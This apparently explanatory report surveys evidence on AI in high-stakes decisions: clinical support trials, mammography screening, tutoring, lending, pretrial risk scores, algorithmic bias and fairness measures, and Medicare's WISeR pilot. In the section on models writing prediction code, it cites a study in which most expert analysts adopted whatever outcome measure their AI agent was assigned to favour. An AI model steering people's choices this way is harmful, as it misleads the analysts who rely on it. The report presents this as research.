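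The tool did not appear to cause serious harm. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, too few to rule out rare dangers. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. That saving excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software, but it suggests that the model's price is not a major obstacle.

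### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening offers the best evidence that AI can take over part of a professional's work without worse results for patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, a commercial AI system gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

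*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. An interval cancer may be one that the radiologists missed, so this measure is closer to what matters to patients than a score on old images.

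| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, which they defined as a rate no more than 20% above the standard one. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI stayed within that limit. Because the interval includes no difference, the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, about 11 fewer cancers among 53,000 women, could be due to chance.

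The firmer gains are in detection and staff time. In a mammography trial, screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. Earlier analyses of the same trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Finding more cancers can lead to unnecessary treatment, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Here the detection rate was higher for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is reassuring. The published results do not show whether fewer women will die, which would take many more years of follow-up to establish.

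The AI in Sweden had one narrow task and a fixed place in the procedure. A low score automatically removed the second reading, whereas the AI in Kenya helped only if a busy clinician chose to take its advice. The Swedish result is therefore a better guide to screening programmes with a similar procedure than to AI in a general clinic.

### Tutoring in schools and universities

Tutoring is not itself a high-stakes decision, but it can change the grades on which such decisions depend. Three randomised trials that reported in 2026 gave very different results:

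| Setting | What students had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, in sessions that teachers led | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from the site without the AI |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor built into the course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

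A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would drop the same student to about the 36th. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) equates the gain there with more than a year of typical progress. The company was testing its own product. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gaps within a class.

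The results likely differ partly because students used the AI more in some trials than in others. In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) found that students in Tennessee seldom opened the AI tutor, so that trial measures the effect of offering a tutor more than how much students can learn from one.

Low use cannot explain why grades fell at the university, where *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course. Students may have relied on the tutor instead of thinking through their coursework, then struggled in exams without it. The tutor may also have replaced better help, such as an instructor's office hours, whereas pupils in Sierra Leone may have had no comparable help to replace. These explanations are plausible, but the three trials differ in country, age group, product and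 measure, so they cannot show which is right. They also do not support using AI to mark exams or judge misconduct, which are different tasks.

### Lending

Evidence from finance mostly concerns machine-learning models that score borrowers by finding patterns in past loans. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from the lender Upstart, whose model considered education and employment as well as credit history. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and average interest rates on the approved loans were 16% lower. Upstart made the comparison itself, and the results do not include how borrowers fared afterwards.

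In at least one randomised experiment, a car-finance company sent some loan applications to an algorithm and others to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the algorithm's loans were more profitable and that fewer of them ended in default. Borrowers also benefit from fewer defaults, since those who default can lose the car and damage their credit record. Higher profit benefits the lender, and part of it can come from charging borrowers more.

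### Pretrial release

A judge who releases a defendant before trial is partly predicting whether that person will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a scoring model on several years of New York City arrests to make the same prediction. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although they see similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results with that judge's.

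In a simulation of pretrial decisions, a court that always followed a model's recommendations could cut missed court dates by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in missed dates.

Risk scores have changed real judges' decisions little. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases rose only slightly, and that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that giving a judge a risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. These scores were simpler than Kleinberg's model, so a better model might have more effect. But as in Kenya, good advice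 changed little when the person receiving it was free to carry on as before. Whether such scores are fair to different groups is a separate dispute.

### Where there is no expert to ask

The doctors in Microsoft's study and the radiologists in Sweden set a high standard for AI to meet, but many people have no access to doctors like them. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. For a patient in a clinic without a doctor, an AI that makes more mistakes than a specialist could still be an improvement.

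Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, which she took for a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that on any other day she would have sent him home. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a clinic may miss serious conditions while it waits for perfect evidence.

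Whether AI can widen access to care remains largely untested. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that he sees the greatest promise in letting health workers see more patients, or in AI that talks to patients directly. The trial tested neither, and every patient in it saw a trained clinician. It is therefore weak evidence for using AI alone in a village with no clinic, where nobody would catch the kind of advice that the panel judged unsafe. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warns that even approved AI can cause harm and that oversight has to continue.

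Both using the tool and withholding it carry a risk. Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day. If the trial's central estimate is right and applies to all of them, leaving AI Consult switched off would mean about five more treatment failures a day. At the unfavourable end of the trial's range, switching it on would cause about one more a day. A trial of 139,000 people could narrow that range, and the model's fees for half of them would come to less than $3,000. Recruiting and following up the patients would cost far more, and the researchers decided against extending the trial because of the effort and resources required.

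## How does an AI system come to discriminate?

Trials report averages, which can hide discrimination. A tool sometimes scores people differently because of their race or sex, and sometimes applies a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Developers seldom intend either result. Both tend to start with ordinary choices about what the system should predict and which records it should learn from.

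### The wrong target

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. One widely used model scored patients by using a year of insurance claims to predict what each would cost the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra care automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

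*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The model predicted spending accurately but underestimated Black patients' needs because it used spending as a proxy for illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but poverty, distance from a clinic, mistrust and doctors' prejudices can each reduce the care that a sick person receives.

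Race was not an input to the software, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity test would have shown cost to be well measured, and the model would have passed.

Obermeyer's team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that removed the racial gap in health. The simulation swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones using their actual health,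 which cannot be known in advance, so the retrained models better indicate what a hospital could achieve.

### Proxies for race and sex

Leaving race out of the inputs did not protect the hospital's patients, and it often fails elsewhere. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness". If a parole model ignores ethnicity but counts previous offences, that count still depends partly on whom the police chose to stop. Most records are affected by similar biases, so developers may have to choose between discarding nearly all their data and keeping biased data. A model can also infer race fairly well from a postcode, a first name and a school combined, even if none of them reveals it alone.

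Ignoring a characteristic such as sex can be unfair. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who treated a woman's high score the same as a man's would have overestimated her risk. The vendor sold a separate version for women, but the county that ProPublica studied did not use it.

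### Groups missing from the data

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error. If 95 of every 100 patients in the data come from one group, getting the other five right reduces that average only slightly, even if their disease looks different. Kusner and Loftus give the example of face detection software that detects Black faces less reliably, probably because its developers trained it largely on White ones. Police face recognition has had similar problems.

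Small samples also make the harm difficult to measure. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* describes a model for finding people at risk of severe flu. Among patients of similar ages, the model identified 40% of the White patients who developed complications and 26% of the Asian patients who did, with a plausible range of 15% to 38% for the Asian patients. A gap probably existed, but it could have been anywhere from two to 25 percentage points.

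More data would help with this problem, but it would not have helped the hospital, because more bills would only have made its forecast of spending more precise.

### Past decisions that shape the record

Records show outcomes that earlier decisions may have changed. Suppose the staff of a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In a certain kind of family, 60% of children would be reported to the hotline again within six months if nobody stepped in, but only 20% are after an investigation and support. If staff have investigated nearly all of these families, the records show a rate close to 20%, and a model trained on those records will rate the families as fairly safe. Staff who trust the model may then stop investigating the families whom investigation helped most.

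The hotline needs to estimate E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a family with recorded features *X*. The records give E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under whatever staff did at the time. The usual fix is to train only on families that staff did not investigate. This works if staff left some families with each combination of recorded features uninvestigated, and if no unrecorded factor affected both the decision to investigate and the outcome.

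When past decisions treated groups differently, the resulting data is distorted differently for each group. Police who patrol one district more heavily will record more arrests there for the same behaviour, and a model trained on arrests will rate that district's residents as more dangerous.

Analysts now ask language models to write prediction software of this kind. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a problem, a list of the variables and ten rows of data, and asked for code. They counted how often the code estimated the outcome without intervention:

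| Setting | Six earlier models, no guidance | Five newer models, no guidance | Six earlier models, told how decisions affect outcomes | Five newer models, told how decisions affect outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Zhang and Coston suspect that models did best on job training because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect. The healthcare row may therefore be closer to what a hospital should expect with its own data.

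In 57% of their unguided child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but wrote code that did not account for this. Most of these answers warned that the predictions did not show what the risk would be without intervention, which would help an analyst who read them closely. However, analysts may still accept a poor choice. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

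A plain description of the setting, only a few sentences long, fixed nearly all of the newer models' code. But someone has to know that the description matters, and each test contained one known trap. Even when the prompt included an instruction to train only on untreated cases, an assumption behind that method appeared in just 21% of the newer models' answers.

### Associations learned from text

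A language model learns from its training text which words and facts tend to occur together, including that nurses are usually women and that newspapers link some neighbourhoods with crime. A developer can at least delete an input from a scoring model, but these associations are not separate inputs that can be deleted. Some are stereotypes, while others accurately describe an unequal world, and the model needs those to answer questions about inequality. The model discriminates when it uses these associations to decide what a particular person should get.

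*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models distinguish description from decision. Its 697 scenarios cover fields such as hiring, housing, education and criminal justice, and each has two equally qualified candidates from different social groups. Every model answered each scenario twice, once about who was *likely* to succeed and once about who *should*. The paper calls the ability to separate these questions normative–descriptive calibration and measures it as the share of equal verdicts when deciding minus the share when predicting.

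Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.55. It treated the candidates equally in 79% of decisions but only about 24% of predictions. GPT-5.5 tended to give equal verdicts on both questions, so it scored −0.14, or 0.02 without an instruction to pick one candidate. When models predicted a winner, they usually named the candidate from the historically privileged group, although in education three of the six more often named the other candidate. The results do not link this behaviour to particular training texts, and the newest models may behave differently.

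### What a counterfactual audit can and cannot find

These scenarios are a form of counterfactual audit, a test that changes only a person's group in otherwise identical cases and compares the outputs. The idea comes from studies in which researchers sent employers matched job applications. To audit a lender's language model, for example, a tester could:

1. take a loan application and make a copy that differs only in the applicant's stated race;
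2. run both versions several times, since a language model's answers can vary;
3. repeat this with hundreds of applications; and
4. compare how often the model approves each version.

Researchers have used such audits on medical advice and mortgage decisions.

Small details of a test's design can distort the comparison. Bhargava and colleagues first listed the privileged candidate before the marginalised one in every scenario, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured one candidate, it usually chose the privileged one. They then reversed the order. On a scale from −1 to +1, the effect of being listed first in hiring scenarios was 0.80, while the effect of group was −0.11, a slight lean towards the marginalised candidate. All six models preferred the first name when forced to choose. Testing only one order would have made what was mostly a preference for the first-listed candidate look like a racial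 preference. In a simplified version of the test, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" shifted a model's average separation score by as much as 0.46.

An audit can miss discrimination even when it is done correctly. The hospital's scoring model did not use race, so an audit that changed a patient's race from Black to White would have left every score unchanged. The bias was in the spending records, which the audit would have held constant. Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so experiments of this kind can understate discrimination.

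One proposal is to ask what a person's record would have looked like had they belonged to another group. To answer this, an analyst must model the causes involved, such as how race affects access to care and how access affects spending. Data alone usually cannot show which causal model is right, so the conclusion depends on assumptions that critics can dispute.

### When a difference is justified

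An AI system's output can be unequal without being unfair. A researcher who asks which of two equally qualified people is more likely to get a job may need to know that employers discriminate. Rating the two as equally likely could hide this discrimination, although declining to guess may sometimes be sensible.

In medicine, risk can differ between groups for reasons, such as age, that a good model should use. The flu model caught a larger share of complications among White patients than among Black patients, but when the developers compared patients of similar ages, the figures were 41.6% and 40.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. Age differences between the groups seem to explain most of the disparity. This gives less reason to suspect the model of discrimination, but it does not help the Black patients it missed, and a clinic might still want a second way to find younger people at risk.

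People disagree about whether equal treatment is the right goal. Bhargava and colleagues use it as their standard for decisions, but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may want a system to prefer the disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified. US employment regulators also look at outcomes. As a rule of thumb, they expect each group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If women have the highest rate and 25% of them receive offers, at least 20% of men should too.

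### Why fairness measures conflict

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a system is fair, because they measure different errors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relationship between these errors in one line:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- *p* is the group's base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.
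- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the system flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else that the system flags by mistake.

This is the earlier formula for the share of correct flags, solved for the false positive rate. Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
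| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of true cases) | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms (20% of all flags) | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system catches the same share of true cases in each. Yet an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. If the system cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and still caught 400 true cases there, flags would no longer be equally reliable, because 94% would be correct in group A compared with 80% in group B.

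Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. A score can mean the same thing in both groups, and give true cases the same average score in each group and likewise for everyone else, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even coming close to meeting all these requirements takes nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a system can flag the same share of each group and also have equal error rates across groups only if base rates are equal or it guesses at random.

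### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
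| Reoffended, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the kind of figure in the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that both were right by their own measure.

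Chouldechova showed that any score with ratings equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors in this population, because the groups reoffended at different rates. That difference explains only part of the gap. If the ratings had been equally reliable and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the White one. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because the score flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of White ones.

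*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the journalists built their sample had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes the reliability figures in the last row of the table, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object to the base rates themselves. COMPAS predicts arrest, and nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. They find that common models add to the racial bias already in the data. They argue that a fairness constraint can leave a model about as accurate at predicting crime, even if it makes the model worse at predicting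 arrests. Their criticism of arrest data is strong, but the lack of data on actual crime also makes it hard to prove that the constrained model predicts crime better.

More accurate prediction would reduce the conflict between fairness measures but not remove it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that when a score's probabilities are right on average, the net unfairness across these measures equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how unevenly the outcome is distributed between groups. Halving the error therefore halves the net unfairness. Many technical fixes only move unfairness from one measure to another, and fixes that reduce accuracy tend to increase it overall.

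How we measure discrimination should depend on what a flag does to people. A false positive can keep a defendant in jail, so the false positive rate deserves particular weight in court. In the hospital programme, a flag brought extra care, so the serious error was missing someone who needed it.

### Compared with human discrimination

Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem holds whether software or people assign the risk scores, so human decision-makers face the same conflict. Courts and banks have less chance to notice it when nobody writes down a probability for each person.

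A biased model can still be an improvement if the people it treats worst do better than they did before. Suppose that loan officers wrongly refuse 30% of creditworthy Black applicants and 15% of creditworthy White applicants, while a model wrongly refuses 12% and 4%. The model's error rate for Black applicants is three times its rate for White applicants, while the officers' is only twice as high, but the model refuses far fewer people in both groups who could have repaid a loan. The bank should adopt the model and keep working on the gap. This reasoning fails if the bank measures creditworthiness badly, because the measured improvement may then not be real.

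The case for using COMPAS is weaker, because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its accuracy at about 65%, roughly what people with no expertise in criminal justice achieve. In the hospital programme, doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Doctors made the final decision for most patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

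Bias is often easier to find in a model than in a person because a tester can rerun the same cases with one detail changed, whereas a judge rehearing a defendant would remember the first hearing. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that, in a test on the hospital cost problem, a method called AEquity could identify the least biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients.

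An algorithm's bias can also be easier to correct than a person's. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer of the hospital software confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. Retraining thousands of doctors would have been much slower, and Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits even after a change in the law.

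Language models are harder to repair in this way because they have no single target to replace and their answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Outside auditors also need access to the system they are testing. Obermeyer's team had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, but most companies keep such systems private.

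## What has gone wrong in healthcare?

Medicare's WISeR pilot is unusually well documented because a lawsuit forced the US government to release about 1,800 pages of records. They contain strong evidence of delay and administrative failure but little evidence of how well the AI assesses medical need. Elsewhere in healthcare, researchers have tested AI software more directly and found biased advice, missed illnesses, and a chatbot that mistook emergencies for minor problems.

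### How WISeR works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot that requires it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In April CMS postponed the requirement for two more services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The pilot excludes emergency care and runs until the end of 2031.

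Six technology companies, one for each state, review the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS expects an answer to an advance request within three days. A licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse, so for refusals WISeR is at the second delegation level, at least on paper. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and can appeal if Medicare denies a claim.

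*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies. Medicare's regional claims contractors still issue the approvals and denials, but they must follow the company's determination. GAO also concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the plan was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO answered that a new decision-maker, with new technology and a different way of earning money, could reach different results under the same rules. It did not find that the companies had wrongly refused claims, and it described the pilot's ultimate effects as unclear.

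### What a refusal is worth

Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending their reviews avert. That share can reach 20%, according to a statement about the lawsuit quoted in Courthouse News. At that rate, a company would earn $400 for refusing a $2,000 procedure if the refusal stood, and nothing for approving it.

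CMS adjusts the payments for quality, including speed and accuracy. But a poor score reduces them by only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that brought the lawsuit. In the example, the company would still receive at least $360. It loses the whole payment if the patient wins an appeal, but it can profit from a wrongful refusal if the patient or the clinic gives up.

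The older arrangement has the opposite fault, because a clinic earns more when it performs more procedures. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. That is a good reason to review some treatments in advance, but reviewers do not have to be paid per refusal.

### Backlogs, blank letters and denials

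Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the companies' replies:

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and reported fixing most of the causes |
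| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start; said that clinical review was unaffected and that it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

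CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report that EFF obtained.

The same files show that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix denied more than it approved. Innovaccer reported a much lower refusal rate in its own figures, presented in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). It had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80%. It had also dismissed about 22%, for example because the service was outside the pilot, and was waiting for medical records on another 15%. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the 80% presumably covers only the cases Innovaccer had decided.

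In Texas, the companies' first answers were favourable in 62% of cases, and human review raised the figure to 84%. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports these results from a *Washington Post* analysis, along with a national approval rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is weak because WISeR covers only services that CMS already suspected of overuse, so a careful reviewer should refuse more of them. The gap between Washington and Ohio is more troubling because a patient's chance of approval probably depended partly on which company had the contract, although the figures cover different months and the mix of requests may differ.

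### Delay and lost care

Hospitals in Washington State have published the most detailed evidence on delay. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reports an April survey of 16 of them, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for a reply and had almost 100 patients waiting for steroid injections. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose income when it blocks a procedure, but CMS's own letters support their account of long waits.

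*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired postman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March. He could not leave the house or drive, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. His doctor appealed, and approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the original request. Edgerly can now walk again. The article also describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he found out only during his first trip that he now needed approval.

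The records do not show how many patients never received care they needed. The best evidence on lost care comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, which compared the six states with others over the pilot's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical visits is an unlikely explanation. Because the data included patients with other insurance, the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

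Levin-Scherz's title treats the missing procedures as low-value care, but the study does not show whether the patients needed them, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges. Some of the procedures may also only have been delayed, because the six months included the worst of the backlog. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients and compare their pain, opioid use and later hospital visits with those of similar patients elsewhere.

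### How much of this did AI cause?

Much of the early trouble, such as a portal that did not open and letters that nobody sent, was typical of a rushed project and would have occurred with any software. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its system was incomplete and not fully tested. EFF's records show that the company planned to approve every advance request automatically until the software was ready, because "auto-affirming is the only path available". If it did, an overly strict AI cannot have caused the early delays in Ohio.

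AI is more likely to have caused some of the disputed refusals. In Texas, 38 of every 100 requests failed at first, and 22 of those 38 later succeeded. This suggests that the first assessment was often wrong or incomplete, although new documents from doctors may explain some of the reversals. Nobody outside the companies can say how the software reaches its recommendations. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented facts, but its inventory of the released files lists contracts, audit procedures and status reports, and no results from such tests.

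Patients have trouble even finding out who made a decision. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, told Knowles that his steroid injection was refused three times before he learned that AI had made the decision. CMS says that clinicians make all such decisions. Both accounts could be partly right if a clinician approved what the software recommended.

The effect of the payment scheme is equally hard to isolate because all six companies share in the savings. CMS could test it by paying some of them a fixed fee per review and comparing their denial rates with those of the others. Without that comparison, the high denial rates in Washington could reflect strict software, the profit motive, poorly trained staff or many weak requests.

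### WISeR in Congress

Congress has come close to stopping the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The current temporary spending law, which expires on 11 December 2026, left the pilot in place, Hanson reports. Democrats, who have led the opposition to the pilot, take control of both chambers on 3 January.

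Lawmakers are still debating the pilot with little data. In June the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter asking CMS for each state's decision times, denials, dismissals and appeals. On 30 October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand renewed her call to end the pilot because of reports that patients were receiving fewer services, but her statement did not quantify the decline (*Gillibrand calls for ending AI-assisted Medicare pilot*, 2026). The stakes could rise, because a 2025 CMS planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services the agency might add.

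### Private insurers and nH Predict

Private insurers were using prediction software in decisions about care well before WISeR. The best-known tool is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compares an older patient leaving hospital with past patients and estimates how long the person will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The estimate may be reasonable for planning, but it becomes dangerous when an insurer treats it as a limit, because some patients recover more slowly than others with similar records.

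Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, found that UnitedHealth managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. Such a target leaves employees little freedom to depart from the prediction, even if a person formally makes each decision.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict software in place of doctors' judgement and knew that it was often wrong. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not determine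 whether the software had wrongly ended anyone's care.

The lawsuit's most quoted figure is that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these refusals. This can't be taken as the software's error rate because, by the complaint's estimate, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean about 200 appeals and more than 180 wins, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but many others may be too ill to try.

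In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for post-hospital care about three times as often as requests overall. As with WISeR, these high refusal rates do not show how much the software contributed.

### Different advice for the same symptoms

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) reports a counterfactual audit of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions, one with no description of the patient's background and the rest with labels for characteristics such as race, income, housing or sexuality. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

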